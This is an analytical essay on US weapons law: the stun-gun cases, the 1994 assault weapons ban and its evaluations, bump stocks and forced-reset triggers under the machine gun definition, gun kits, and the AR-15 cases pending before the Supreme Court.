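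Justice Alito (2016), joined by Justice Clarence Thomas in a separate opinion in *Caetano v. Massachusetts*, asked whether law-abiding citizens commonly possess stun guns for lawful purposes today. Massachusetts had acknowledged that about 200,000 civilians owned them in 2009. Alito also cited a Michigan court's finding that private citizens had bought hundreds of thousands of stun guns and Tasers. (A Taser fires electrodes on wires, so it works at a distance.) Civilians could apparently own these weapons legally in 45 states. Spina had noted that firearms vastly outnumber stun guns, but Alito considered this irrelevant because the same comparison would let a state ban every weapon except the handgun.

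Two hundred thousand owners is fewer than one American adult in a thousand, so a weapon can be "common" in Alito's sense even if very few people own it. He did not set a minimum or say whether courts should count owners, weapons or sales. He also counted the states that allow stun guns, which is close to the practice Breyer had criticized, deciding which regulations are permissible by looking at what existing regulations permit.

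The circularity is less of a problem here, because Alito was comparing one state's ban with what the other states allowed. Massachusetts banned stun guns in 1986, several years before they were first sold to the public, according to the trial record, which put those sales in the early 1990s. That date may be too late, since legislators seldom ban what nobody sells. Banning early did not save the law, because people in other states kept buying stun guns. Congress, however, can ban a weapon in every state at once, leaving no buyers elsewhere to make it common.

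The parties settled Caetano's case, so the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court next considered the ban in the case of another defendant, whom police had found with a stun gun in his pocket. In *Ramirez v. Commonwealth* (2018), the court concluded that the state may license stun guns, keep them from felons and bar them from schools, but may not ban them for all civilians. The judges would have liked to save part of the statute, but the legislature had written that "no person" may possess a stun gun, with exceptions for police and suppliers, and they could not narrow those words without writing a new law. They struck down the whole provision, although this left no state law to stop violent felons or children from having stun guns until the legislature acted.

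### "And" or "or"

Alito also maintained that "dangerous and unusual" is a conjunctive test, so a government may ban a weapon only if it is both. Blackstone had written "dangerous *or* unusual". The two versions give different results only for weapons that are very dangerous but common, and for weapons that are mild but rare. A government could ban both kinds under the "or" version and neither under Alito's.

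Alito thought the Court's unsigned opinion had accepted that a weapon must be both dangerous and unusual to be banned. The opinion gives that reading some support. Spina had found stun guns both dangerous and unusual, and the justices rejected only the second finding. If danger alone could justify a ban, they would have had to deal with the first finding too. But Spina had treated both as necessary for a ban, so the justices could reject his explanation without choosing a test. They wrote that his explanation contradicted their precedents, and did not rule on the ban itself.

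Smith reaches Alito's conclusion by definition, arguing that weapons in common use are not unusual, so a government cannot ban them however dangerous they are. Other judges have given danger more weight. Baude and Leider describe a federal trial court in Illinois that upheld a ban on certain semi-automatic rifles because it believed history leaves particularly dangerous weapons unprotected. A judge could also read "dangerous and unusual" as a single idea, "unusually dangerous". "Unusual" would then describe the degree of danger, and a court would not need to count owners.

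The meaning of "dangerous" matters as much as the requirement that a weapon be both dangerous and unusual. Spina called a weapon dangerous if its maker designed it to cause death or great bodily harm, a definition that covers every firearm. Alito correctly objected that it would cover virtually every weapon the amendment protects. If all weapons are dangerous, the requirement that both words apply makes no difference, and the test depends only on how many people own the weapon. For "dangerous" to exclude any weapon, courts would have to decide how much danger is too much, which would require measuring what a weapon can do. Alito did not propose a measure. He thought a weapon's danger was irrelevant if people commonly use weapons of its class for lawful purposes, and he noted that the state's own witness had called stun guns "non-lethal force".

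### A weapon's first day

Nobody owns a weapon on the day it goes on sale, so it cannot yet be in common use. Alito's ownership figure dates from 37 years after the first stun gun patent, and a court asking his question in 1973 could hardly have called stun guns common. *Caetano* therefore helps weapons invented after 1791, but not one that first went on sale this year.

Alito compared stun guns to other inventions that the founders had never seen. He wrote that the First Amendment covers electronic communications and that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, covers electronic imaging devices. The first comparison supports a broader rule than he wanted, because the First Amendment protects a message even if its author is the first customer of a new service. If the Second Amendment worked the same way, it would protect weapons as soon as they were introduced, and common use could not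 be the test. The imaging case he cited is a closer match, because the Court there asked whether the public generally used the device.

Requiring a weapon to be both dangerous and unusual before a government may ban it would help some new weapons. A new weapon is always unusual, so whether it can be banned would depend on whether it is dangerous. A new kind of stun gun might be protected, but a new kind of grenade launcher would not be. Smith adds that every weapon a person can carry is presumed to be protected and that the government must prove it dangerous and unusual. When a weapon is new, however, the government can easily prove that it is unusual.

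Courts could also compare a new weapon with ones that are already protected. Nobody owns next year's pistol yet, but a judge would surely treat it as a handgun. As Alito noted, the revolver and the semi-automatic pistol were invented in the nineteenth century, and they are now the usual weapons for self-defence.

It is difficult to decide which class of weapons to count. The Michigan court's sales figure combined stun guns, which work by contact, with Tasers, which work at a distance. If the class is "electrical weapons", hundreds of thousands of earlier sales count toward common use for a device that delivers a shock in a new way, but none do if a judge defines the class by how the weapon delivers the shock.

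Baude and Leider warn that analogies help "only to a point", because a judge first needs a theory of which similarities matter. Some courts have compared today's rifle bans to nineteenth-century laws against bowie knives, because both targeted weapons lawmakers considered dangerous. Baude and Leider find the comparison reasonable in the abstract but backwards, because judges had allowed bans on weapons like bowie knives on the reasoning that these weapons suited criminals and had no military value, while the rifles do have military value.

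Baude and Leider would have judges reason from the purpose of the right, which they think includes defending the community. A judge could apply this test to a new weapon without counting how many people own it. But the test again makes military usefulness relevant, as in *Miller*, and it might not help someone in Caetano's position. Baude and Leider would deny protection to switchblades and nunchucks because they are small, concealable and of no use for public defence, and the same reasoning could easily exclude a stun gun that fits in a purse.

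Under McClellan's two-part rule, a government may ban a type of weapon only if the weapon has no lawful use and violent criminals favour it. Legislators therefore could not ban a new type of weapon until criminals had taken it up. In 2018, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court listed several crimes involving stun guns, including a murder in which the victim was shocked repeatedly and then strangled, and a case of domestic abuse in which the man used a stun gun on his victim. If Breyer is right about *Heller*, legislators have to act before they have this kind of evidence, which McClellan's rule would not allow.

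## Federal gun statutes that manufacturers designed around: the 1994 rifle ban and the machine gun definition

In 1994, the same year the Sixth Circuit struck down Columbus's list of 46 guns, Congress passed a national assault weapons ban with its own list. The ban took effect on 13 September and expired ten years later. For machine guns, which it had restricted since 1934, Congress instead used a definition based on how they fire. Manufacturers found legal substitutes for both kinds of weapon by removing a few outward parts from the banned rifles and by using a mechanism that the 1934 definition did not cover to come close to a machine gun's rate of fire.

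### A list, a features test and a list of exceptions

The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the 1994 ban twice for the Justice Department. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) explains that Congress made it illegal to manufacture, transfer or possess nine groups of guns, including the Colt AR-15, the Uzi, AK-type rifles and the TEC-9 pistol. Congress also banned "copies or duplicates" from any manufacturer, which prevented other companies from selling identical rifles, as seven had been free to do in Columbus.

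Congress added a design-feature limit for guns it had not named. A semi-automatic rifle that accepted a detachable magazine was also an assault weapon if it had at least two of these five features:

- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that sticks out beneath the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash hider, or a threaded barrel that can take one
- a grenade launcher

Pistols and shotguns had their own lists. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that applies the gun laws, eventually identified 118 models and variations that the ban covered.

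Supporters of the ban argued that a pistol grip on a rifle, or a shroud around a pistol's hot barrel, helps a shooter keep control while firing quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* reports that opponents considered the features largely cosmetic, because the banned guns fired one round per trigger pull like any other semi-automatic. Koper and colleagues mostly agree with the opponents on this point. They write that the features "have little to do with the weapons' operation" and consider a large magazine the most important functional part of most assault weapons. Congress separately banned new magazines that hold more than ten rounds, whatever gun they fit.

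The 1994 ban also exempted several hundred hunting and sporting guns, listed by name in an appendix, 86 of them semi-automatic. One was the Ruger Mini-14, which can take large magazines made for military rifles, although a Mini-14 with a folding stock was not exempt. Every gun and magazine made before the ban also remained legal to own and sell. Americans then had at least 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million large magazines, and importers brought in another 4.7 million pre-ban magazines between 1995 and 2000.

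An earlier draft of the bill covered "substantial substitutes" as well as exact copies. Legislators dropped that phrase to win more votes, which made the law clearer but easier to avoid. The phrase would have covered many of the guns that manufacturers brought out next, though a gun owner would have had as much trouble applying it as the "slight modifications" clause that the Sixth Circuit struck down.

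### The "after ban" pistol

Police recovered the TEC-9 from criminals more often than any other assault weapon. Its manufacturer, Intratec, responded to the ban with the AB-10, short for "after ban". It was a TEC-9 without the threaded barrel and barrel shroud. It still took its magazine outside the grip, but that was only one of the features on the law's list for pistols, and a pistol needed two to be banned under that list. New magazines for the AB-10 could hold only ten rounds, but it also accepted the old 32-round magazines, which people could still buy.

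Colt did much the same with the AR-15. It sold a rifle called the Match Target without the flash hider, threaded barrel or bayonet mount. It kept the pistol grip as the one permitted feature. The rifle fired the same ammunition in the same way and accepted magazines made for the AR-15 and the military M16. By July 2004, more than 40 companies were selling "post-ban" guns, according to the Violence Policy Center's *New Study Reveals More Than 40 Gunmakers Currently Marketing Assault Weapons* (2004). The centre, which campaigns for gun control, estimated that the industry had marketed more than a million of them since the ban began.

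In April 1998, the Clinton administration tried a limit closer to function. It stopped imports of 58 rifle models that had passed the 1994 features test but could accept large magazines made for military rifles. The order avoided most of the uncertainty that Gerald Smolak had faced over his hunting rifle in Columbus, because it referred to magazines that armies already used and regulated importers rather than gun owners. Police requests to trace these rifles fell by 30 per cent from 1998 to 2002, while requests for all guns rose. Koper and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the order worked.

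### What Koper measured

A ban on selling new guns can reduce deaths only if the guns become scarcer or more expensive, criminals then use them less, and the weapons criminals use instead do less harm. Koper looked for evidence of each step.

*Impact Evaluation of the Public Safety and Recreational Firearms Use Protection Act* (Roth, Koper and colleagues, 1997), the first evaluation of the ban, covered the period just after it. Dealers and collectors had expected the ban, and prices of some assault weapons rose by more than 50 per cent during 1994. Manufacturers responded by making more than twice their usual number that year, all of which stayed legal. By early 1996 prices had fallen almost to their old level. Public debate over a ban can therefore increase the number of weapons the legislature wants to reduce. The extra sales could also help the weapons gain constitutional protection under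 the common-use test the Supreme Court adopted in 2008.

Gun murders fell in 1995 by more than earlier trends predicted, but the banned guns were used too rarely for the ban to explain a drop that large. The researchers also found no change in the number of victims per shooting or wounds per victim, where they expected to see an effect first.

For the 2004 evaluation, Koper and colleagues followed prices, production and police data for longer. They found that assault weapons' share of the guns used in crime fell by 17 to 72 per cent in all six places they studied (Baltimore, Miami, Milwaukee, Boston, St. Louis and Anchorage). Nationally, assault weapons' share of the guns that police asked ATF to trace fell from 5.4 per cent in 1992–93 to 1.6 per cent in 2001–02.

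The national figure is less impressive than it looks, because police changed what they traced. Koper and colleagues give an example of a department that recovers 100 guns a year, two of them assault weapons. At first it asks ATF to trace only 20 guns, one of them an assault weapon, so assault weapons make up 5 per cent of its requests. If it later traces all 100, the share falls to 2 per cent, even though criminals are using the same guns. Something like this happened nationally, as annual requests rose from about 42,000 in 1991 to 230,000 in 2002.

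Koper and colleagues still think part of the decline was real. Tracing grew by 46 per cent from 1990 to 1993, before the ban, yet the share of assault weapons held steady. In 1999 and 2000, when total requests fell by 2 or 3 per cent a year, requests for assault weapons fell by 11 per cent. The city data also show a decline and are less affected by this problem, though the researchers chose the cities for their records and not at random.

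The decline came mostly from pistols. Production of the TEC-9 and similar pistols, including the legal versions, fell by 80 per cent between 1993–94 and 1996–97. Sales of cheap handguns in general also fell as crime fell, but less sharply, and Intratec went out of business after 1999. Koper and colleagues infer that people who wanted a TEC-9 did not much want an AB-10. Rifle buyers accepted the legal versions more readily. Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by half, then more than doubled, and was higher in 1999 than in 1994. The researchers found no clear decline in criminals' use of assault rifles. They also could not always tell a banned rifle from a legal one in the records, because some manufacturers had kept the old model name for the new version.

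Criminals' use of large magazines stayed steady or rose until at least the late 1990s in the four places with data, probably because so many pre-ban magazines remained on the market. This matters more than the fall in assault weapon use, because before the ban large magazines were on 14 to 26 per cent of the guns used in crime, while assault weapons made up about 2 per cent in most studies. Eliminating assault weapons entirely could therefore have prevented at most about 2 per cent of gun crimes.

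Koper and colleagues therefore could not credit the ban with any of the decade's fall in gun violence, and they predicted that the effects of renewing it would be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement". They left open the possibility that such a law could work. The ban's exemptions meant that any effect would come slowly, and in one city, attacks with more than ten shots made up 3 per cent of handgun attacks but produced almost 5 per cent of the victims.

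Congress let the ban expire in September 2004. Researchers have since concentrated on mass shootings, in which assault weapons and large magazines are more common, but such shootings are so rare that any estimate is unreliable. In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the last scheduled edition of its review of gun-policy research, which covers 207 studies. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), quotes RAND as finding "inconclusive evidence" about the effect of assault weapon bans on mass shootings and "limited evidence" that bans on large magazines reduce them. NRA-ILA presents both findings as a lack of support for bans. That is fair for the gun bans, although inconclusive evidence does not show that they fail. The limited evidence on magazine bans does offer some support for them, and it fits Koper's view that magazines matter more than features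 such as bayonet mounts.

*Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* (2025) notes that members of the House introduced a bill for a new federal ban in April 2025. Like Congress in 1994, the bill's drafters have to choose whether to define the banned guns by visible features or by the abilities that make a gun dangerous.

### "A single function of the trigger"

The machine gun definition seems to avoid this problem because it contains no model names or list of parts. Under the National Firearms Act, a machine gun is any weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot, without manual reloading ...". The definition also covers weapons designed to shoot this way, weapons that can be readily restored to do so, and parts for converting other guns. The Act imposed a tax and registration, and in 1986 Congress also made it a crime for civilians to possess a machine gun unless they already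 owned it lawfully.

With a semi-automatic rifle such as the AR-15, the shooter has to let the trigger move forward before firing again. A bump stock speeds this up. It replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter holds his trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the rifle forward with his other hand. When the gun fires, the recoil drives it backward, away from his finger, and the trigger resets. His forward push then bumps the trigger into his finger again, and the cycle repeats for as long as he keeps pushing.

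ATF concluded on more than ten occasions that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. In October 2017 a man using rifles with bump stocks fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Members of Congress proposed bills to ban the devices, but none passed. ATF then reversed itself in 2018, issuing a rule that classified bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that only legislation could achieve it and that the gun lobby would attack ATF's reasoning in court.

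Michael Cargill handed in two bump stocks under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). The justices had to decide only whether Congress's definition of a machine gun covered the device, and the Second Amendment was not at issue.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, took "function of the trigger" to mean the movement of the trigger that fires the gun. With or without a bump stock, the trigger has to reset before every shot, so each shot is a separate function. He added that even if the whole burst counted as one function, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep pushing with his other hand with the right amount of force. ATF had accepted similar reasoning about the Ithaca Model 37, an old pump-action shotgun. Its user can fire repeatedly by holding the trigger down and working the pump,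 but ATF did not call that automatic.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, thought that the function of a trigger is what it lets a person do. On her reading, a shooter who starts a burst with one action has used a single function of the trigger, whatever the trigger itself does afterward. She found good evidence for this in the 1934 hearings, where the president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase and explained it as "a single pull of the trigger". Both congressional committees described the definition the same way. She also pointed out that an M16, which everyone calls automatic, needs steady pressure too, backward on the trigger instead of forward on the barrel.

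Thomas's best reply was that Sotomayor's reading covers too much. A practised shooter can bump fire an ordinary AR-15 with no accessory, by hooking his trigger finger through a belt loop and pushing the rifle forward. If one initial pull plus forward pressure makes a rifle a machine gun, then every AR-15 would seem to be one already, which neither ATF nor the dissenters believed. Sotomayor answered that without the stock, a shooter needs strength and skill to control the recoil and keep his finger in place, and that the stock automates this. Her distinction is sensible, but it is a matter of degree, and the statute provides no way to measure how much help a device may give.

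Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but conceded much of the dissent's argument about purpose, writing that the Congress of 1934 would not have seen "any material difference" between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. But he considered the text clear and said the remedy was for Congress to amend it.

### Mechanism and effect

Sotomayor gave firing rates for the different weapons. Her figures are rough because they come from the oral argument, a gun-control group's brief and a Defense Department web page. The last column below shows how long a 30-round magazine would last at each rate.

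| Weapon and shooter | Rounds per minute | Seconds to fire 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | about 60 | 30 |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | up to 180 | 10 |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400–800 | 2.3–4.5 |
| M16 on automatic | 700–950 | 1.9–2.6 |

A rifle with a bump stock is like an M16 in its effect, but as Thomas read the law, its mechanism puts it with the ordinary AR-15. The machine gun definition describes an ability, and Thomas calls it one, but it is the ability to fire in a particular way. The law will therefore treat two guns differently if their triggers move differently, even if both can put the same number of bullets into a crowd in the same time.

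Thomas noted that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. A limit of 300 rounds a minute, for example, would cover the M16 and the bump stock but not anyone pulling a trigger by hand. The main attraction of defining a weapon by its effect is that the limit would also cover any later device that reached that speed, however it worked.

Such a limit would need a careful test, though. A skilled shooter with a belt loop might get an ordinary AR-15 past 300 rounds a minute, and a law about what the rifle "can" do would then cover millions of rifles that their owners never fire that way. Congress would have to specify who does the shooting and how, as it specified a 170-pound rider for the electric bicycle, and also how long the test lasts. At 800 rounds a minute, a 30-round magazine is empty in just over two seconds, so a full-minute test that counted the time spent changing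 magazines would give a much lower rate than a test of a single burst.

An effect limit would also exempt some weapons that the 1934 definition covers. A gun that fires two shots per trigger pull is a machine gun under that definition, even if the shooter can manage only 50 pulls a minute. At that pace it fires 100 rounds a minute, well below a limit of 300.

One bill after the Las Vegas shooting took a middle course, covering devices designed "to accelerate the rate of fire" of a semi-automatic rifle. That wording describes an effect without setting a numerical limit. But a lighter trigger also helps a competitive shooter fire faster, and a court would have had to decide whether the bill covered it.

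The mechanical definition has a practical advantage. An examiner can open the gun, work the trigger and count the shots, and the result does not depend on who is holding the gun. Manufacturers benefit from the same certainty, because they can check a new design against the definition before they sell it. Sotomayor quoted an advertisement that called bump stocks "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

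She argued that the majority had made the law easy to evade, and that courts should avoid such readings. Thomas replied that the definition still covers every traditional machine gun, and that a law can be useful even if it draws a narrower line than its purpose might suggest. He was right that the law is still useful, but the narrow line leaves people exposed to the next device that falls outside it, and Congress has not amended the definition to protect them.

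### Forced-reset triggers

The next device, the forced-reset trigger, was already on sale. It resets by pushing the trigger back against the shooter's finger after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pressing will fire repeatedly. Sotomayor wrote that it feels to the user much like an M16. ATF had classified these triggers as machine guns, and in 2023 the government sued the main manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers, over a model called the FRT-15. The government also brought a case to keep more than a thousand triggers and gun parts it had seized, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forced-Reset Triggers*.

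Cargill had not challenged that classification, and his lawyer had told the justices that forced-reset triggers might be among the "harder cases". Less than six weeks after the bump stock ruling, a federal court in Texas applied Thomas's reasoning and held that the FRT-15 and a similar product, the Wide-Open Trigger, are not machine guns. The trigger resets between shots, so each shot is a new function of the trigger, even though the device does the resetting.

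The government appealed, but in 2025, after the change of administration, the Department of Justice settled with Rare Breed, citing both rulings, and ATF agreed to return triggers it had seized. In a notice updated on 1 May 2026, ATF tells owners that possessing the two products does not violate federal law, but warns that some states ban such triggers independently. More than a dozen of those states had sued to stop the returns. Bloomberg Law's *States Drop Suit Over DOJ Reversal on Forced Reset Gun Triggers* (2026) reports that they dropped the case in April 2026 because the federal government had kept its promise not to return triggers to their territory. Rare Breed also confirmed in court that it would not sell there, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

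In less than a decade, bump stocks went from legal to illegal and back, and forced-reset triggers went from illegal to legal, because ATF and the courts changed how they read a definition that Congress left unchanged. A definition based on mechanism is clear for the mechanisms its drafters knew, but for a new one, someone has to decide what counts as the trigger and its function, and an owner may wait years to find out which reading was right.

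### What the owner has to know

A mechanism can also be invisible from outside. An AR-15 becomes a machine gun if someone fits a small part called an auto sear, which releases the hammer again while the trigger is still back. Someone who buys the rifle second-hand may not know the part is there.

In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the owner knew of the features that made his rifle a machine gun. Police had found an AR-15 with a filed-down metal stop and several internal M16 parts in Harold Staples's home. Government testers got it to fire more than one shot per trigger pull. Staples said it had never done so for him and that he hadn't known it could. The trial judge told the jury that his lack of knowledge didn't matter, and it convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Thomas, again writing for the majority, reasoned that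 Americans lawfully own so many guns that merely having one does not warn a person that he may be committing a serious crime.

This is close to the fix Judge Merritt suggested for the Columbus ordinance, and it would have protected Smolak. It makes a law about hidden abilities much fairer to individuals, but it also makes some guilty owners harder to convict.

But *Staples* protects only people who are mistaken about the gun, not about the law. Someone who owned a bump stock in 2019 knew how it worked. If ATF's reading had been correct, he could not have defended himself by saying he thought a rifle fitted with one was legal, even though ATF itself had said so for years.

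### Guns that are not finished yet

Companies sell kits of parts that cannot fire until the buyer assembles them into a gun at home. Many sellers maintained that a kit was not a "firearm" under the Gun Control Act of 1968, so they sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, and the traces almost always failed.

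The 1968 definition of a firearm covers any weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so, which includes some weapons that cannot yet fire. In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied this definition to kits. The agency said it would consider how much time, skill and equipment a kit requires, and whether the buyer can easily get any missing parts. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Act never covers a kit, however complete.

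The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion focused on one product, a pistol kit that Polymer80 sold under the name "Buy Build Shoot". ATF had given the kit to someone who had never seen one before, and that person built a working pistol in 21 minutes using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

Gorsuch first had to show that a box of parts can be a "weapon". He said people often use the word for a finished thing when they mean an unfinished one, as when a friend talks about the table he just bought at IKEA and still has to assemble. The challengers' best counterargument was that Congress had mentioned combinations of parts in its definitions of silencers and bombs but not in its definition of a firearm. Gorsuch agreed that this made the firearm definition narrower than the other two, but not that it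 excluded every kit.

He took his standard for "readily" from the statute. Congress had written that a starter gun, which fires blanks at sports events, counts as a weapon. A starter gun can't fire a bullet until somebody drills out its blocked barrel, which takes a person with no special knowledge less than an hour. He reasoned that if this is ready conversion, 21 minutes of work on a Polymer80 kit must be too. Congress had set no time limit, but its example gave him a conversion to compare with the ATF test, which specified a beginner, ordinary tools and public instructions.

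The example settles only the easy cases. Gorsuch did not say that an hour is the maximum, or whether a kit would still count if it needed a skilled machinist for ten minutes. He compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap, and left the harder cases for later. The challengers had claimed that ATF could never regulate a kit, so one clear example was enough to defeat that claim.

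Four justices, including Gorsuch, were in the majority in both this case and the bump stock case, and the difference between the two statutes explains why. Congress defined a machine gun in 1934 by how its trigger works, but its 1968 definition of a firearm described a result, a projectile leaving a barrel, and included weapons that someone could easily make capable of that. A kit maker cannot escape the 1968 definition by inventing a new way to assemble a pistol. The consequences were also less severe, since a seller whose kit counts as a firearm can keep selling it with a licence, a serial number and a background check, while a bump stock owner faced prosecution.

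Kit makers can still respond by selling less complete kits, for example by leaving out the drill guide or selling the frame and the barrel in separate boxes. ATF's rule partly addresses this by letting the agency consider whether the missing parts are easy to get elsewhere, but the Court has not yet decided how incomplete a kit must be before it no longer counts as a gun.

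## The AR-15 cases now before the Supreme Court

The disputes over bump stocks and gun kits were about how to interpret federal statutes, but on 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court heard two cases about whether weapons bans are constitutional. *Khaya v. Cook County* concerns a 1993 ordinance from the Illinois county that includes Chicago, and *Grant v. Higgins* concerns a Connecticut law. Both make it a crime to possess an AR-15 or a similar semi-automatic rifle, and gun owners argue that both violate the Second Amendment.

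Connecticut first restricted AR-15s in 1993, according to *Amy Coney Barrett confronts gun rights lawyer on 'social problem' of AR-15s* (Gooding, 2026). The legislature tightened the law after a man with an AR-15-style rifle murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, and tightened it again in 2023.

Both laws define an "assault weapon" partly by a list of models and partly by design features. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Sauer, Dhillon and colleagues make the federal government's case for the gun owners, noting that both laws list the AR-15 by name and that its grip and stock would bring it under both bans even if it weren't named. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the bans just by renaming the rifle or just by removing the listed parts, but it might by doing both, as Colt did under the 1994 federal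 ban.

The name "AR-15" also now describes a design rather than one company's product. ArmaLite developed the rifle in 1956, and several other companies made their own versions after the patent expired in 1977. The question in the Supreme Court's *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL* (2026) is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess "AR-15 platform and similar semiautomatic rifles". The word "similar" raises the same difficulty as the "slight modifications" clause in Columbus.

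On 29 October the lead plaintiff in the Cook County, Illinois, case, Cutberto Viramontes, asked to leave the lawsuit without giving a reason. The county then argued that the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, because the other individual plaintiff, Christopher Khaya, wanted an IMI Galil and not an AR-15. The challengers replied that the question before the Court covers similar rifles and that Khaya also wants an AR-15-type rifle. The justices let Viramontes withdraw and postponed the mootness question until after the argument (Cruise, 2026, *The Supreme Court Heard the AR-15 Case*). They could still dismiss the Cook County case without ruling on the rifles, but that would not affect the Connecticut case.

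### How judges have to use history

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's licensing law for carrying concealed guns and set a method for all Second Amendment cases. A judge first decides whether the law restricts something the amendment's words cover, such as keeping "arms". If it does, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Evidence that the law saves lives is not enough, because the majority did not want judges making "difficult empirical judgments".

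Lower courts disagreed about how closely an old law had to match a modern one. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed governments to disarm people under domestic-violence restraining orders and explained that a modern law needs a "historical analogue" but not a "historical twin" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Courts now look for the principle behind the old laws.

Connecticut can therefore point to older restrictions on other weapons, provided that legislators had a comparable reason for them. It does not need a ban on semi-automatic rifles from 1791, which could not exist because companies first sold such rifles between 1903 and 1906. Both sides cite the nineteenth-century laws against bowie knives. The principle behind those laws might also cover the AR-15 if judges upheld them because the knives were especially dangerous, but it probably doesn't if judges upheld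 them because law-abiding people did not commonly carry such knives.

The method also changes which side loses when evidence is missing. In *Miller*, nobody had shown that a short shotgun was useful to a militia, and the Court counted that against the gun's owners. At *Bruen*'s historical step, missing evidence counts against the government.

### Weapons for soldiers

The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the state's ban in *Bevis v. City of Naperville* (2023). The judges concluded that AR-15s are "military-grade" weapons and so are not "arms" in the constitutional sense. They added that even if the rifles were arms, legislatures could ban them as "especially dangerous". They compared the AR-15 to the M16, which governments may ban according to Scalia's opinion in *Heller*. When the Cook County case reached the same court, *Bevis* was binding precedent, so the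 county won.

The Seventh Circuit treated whether a weapon is military as part of the definition of "arms", so the question is decided before the government has to prove anything. Sauer and colleagues object that this relieves the government of its burden, and they have the better argument about the text, since *Heller* treated all firearms as arms. They instead exclude the M16 at the historical step, arguing that civilians never widely owned fully automatic guns and that governments have traditionally banned them.

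The federal government also denies that the AR-15 is a military weapon, because it fires one shot per function of the trigger and the government knows of no army that uses it. That is hard to reconcile with the brief from the Minnesota gun owners' groups, who support the same side but told the justices that armies do issue semi-automatic versions. The Minnesota groups were arguing from *Miller*, under which military use helps the gun owner's case, while the federal government was answering *Bevis*, which counts military use against the owner.

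A rifle's military origin is weak evidence. The Glock 17, which Sauer and colleagues call the world's most popular handgun, was also a military design. Judge Richardson, dissenting in a Fourth Circuit case about Maryland's ban, explained that civilians end up with such guns because lethality, accuracy, durability and manoeuvrability help householders as well as soldiers. A military-use test has to rest on some ability that soldiers want but civilians have no lawful use for. The obvious candidate is automatic fire, which the AR-15 lacks.

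The Illinois ban returned to the Seventh Circuit with a fuller record after a four-day trial, in which a judge ruled that it violated the Second Amendment. In July 2026 a divided panel reversed that ruling. Chief Judge Brennan dissented, writing that Americans had "overwhelmingly chosen" the AR-15. A longer trial can't resolve this disagreement, because judges must first agree whether the relevant fact is what the rifle does or how many people chose it.

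### Unusually dangerous weapons

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025), which covers Connecticut, assumed that AR-15s are arms and went straight to the history. It described the state's laws as "targeted restrictions on unusually dangerous weapons" that leave people plenty of legal alternatives for self-defence. The challengers had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending the laws while the lawsuit continued, so the judges had to decide only whether the challengers were likely to win.

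A judge can decide whether a weapon is "unusually dangerous" without counting its owners. The Second Circuit dismissed the common-use test as a "trivial counting exercise" that might one day protect nuclear warheads if enough people bought them. Justice Clarence Thomas had already answered the warhead example in an earlier case, saying that no reasonable person would think of defending himself with one. His answer covers warheads, but not a weapon that one person could carry and plausibly use against an intruder.

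In a separate opinion joined by both of her colleagues, Judge Nathan wrote that the common-use test lacks historical support. She quoted Blackstone's phrase "dangerous *or* unusual weapons". Sauer and colleagues answer that old English authorities let people wear "common Weapons" as long as they did not terrify anyone. Both arguments rely on the offence of going about armed in public, so neither gives much support to a rule about what someone may keep at home.

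Maryland's ban, passed in 2013, reached the full Fourth Circuit in *Bianchi v. Brown* (2024). The majority upheld it because they thought the AR-15 resembled the M16, was of limited use for self-defence, and was especially dangerous. They also compared the ban to the bowie knife laws.

Sauer and colleagues reply that nineteenth-century judges never relied on danger alone and also stressed that the knives were "not usual". They cite *Aymette*, which only partly supports them. Judge Green sorted weapons by whether soldiers usually employed them in "civilized warfare", not by how many Tennesseans owned them. His reasoning would help a rifle owner, but only because the rifle is good for fighting, and the Fourth Circuit counted that against it.

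The claim that the rifle is of little use for self-defence is also doubtful. A handgun is easier to reach and carry, and easier for a weaker person to manage, but a rifle is steadier, more accurate and more powerful. The Second Circuit pointed out that Connecticut residents can still defend themselves with handguns. As an appeals judge in 2011, Brett Kavanaugh compared that argument to saying that books can be banned because people can still read newspapers. *Heller* gives him some support, since the majority rejected the argument that Washington could ban handguns as long as it allowed rifles and shotguns.

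### Counting owners or counting states

In 2026 the full Third Circuit ruled the other way in a New Jersey case, holding that because AR-15s are in common use, a state may not ban them.

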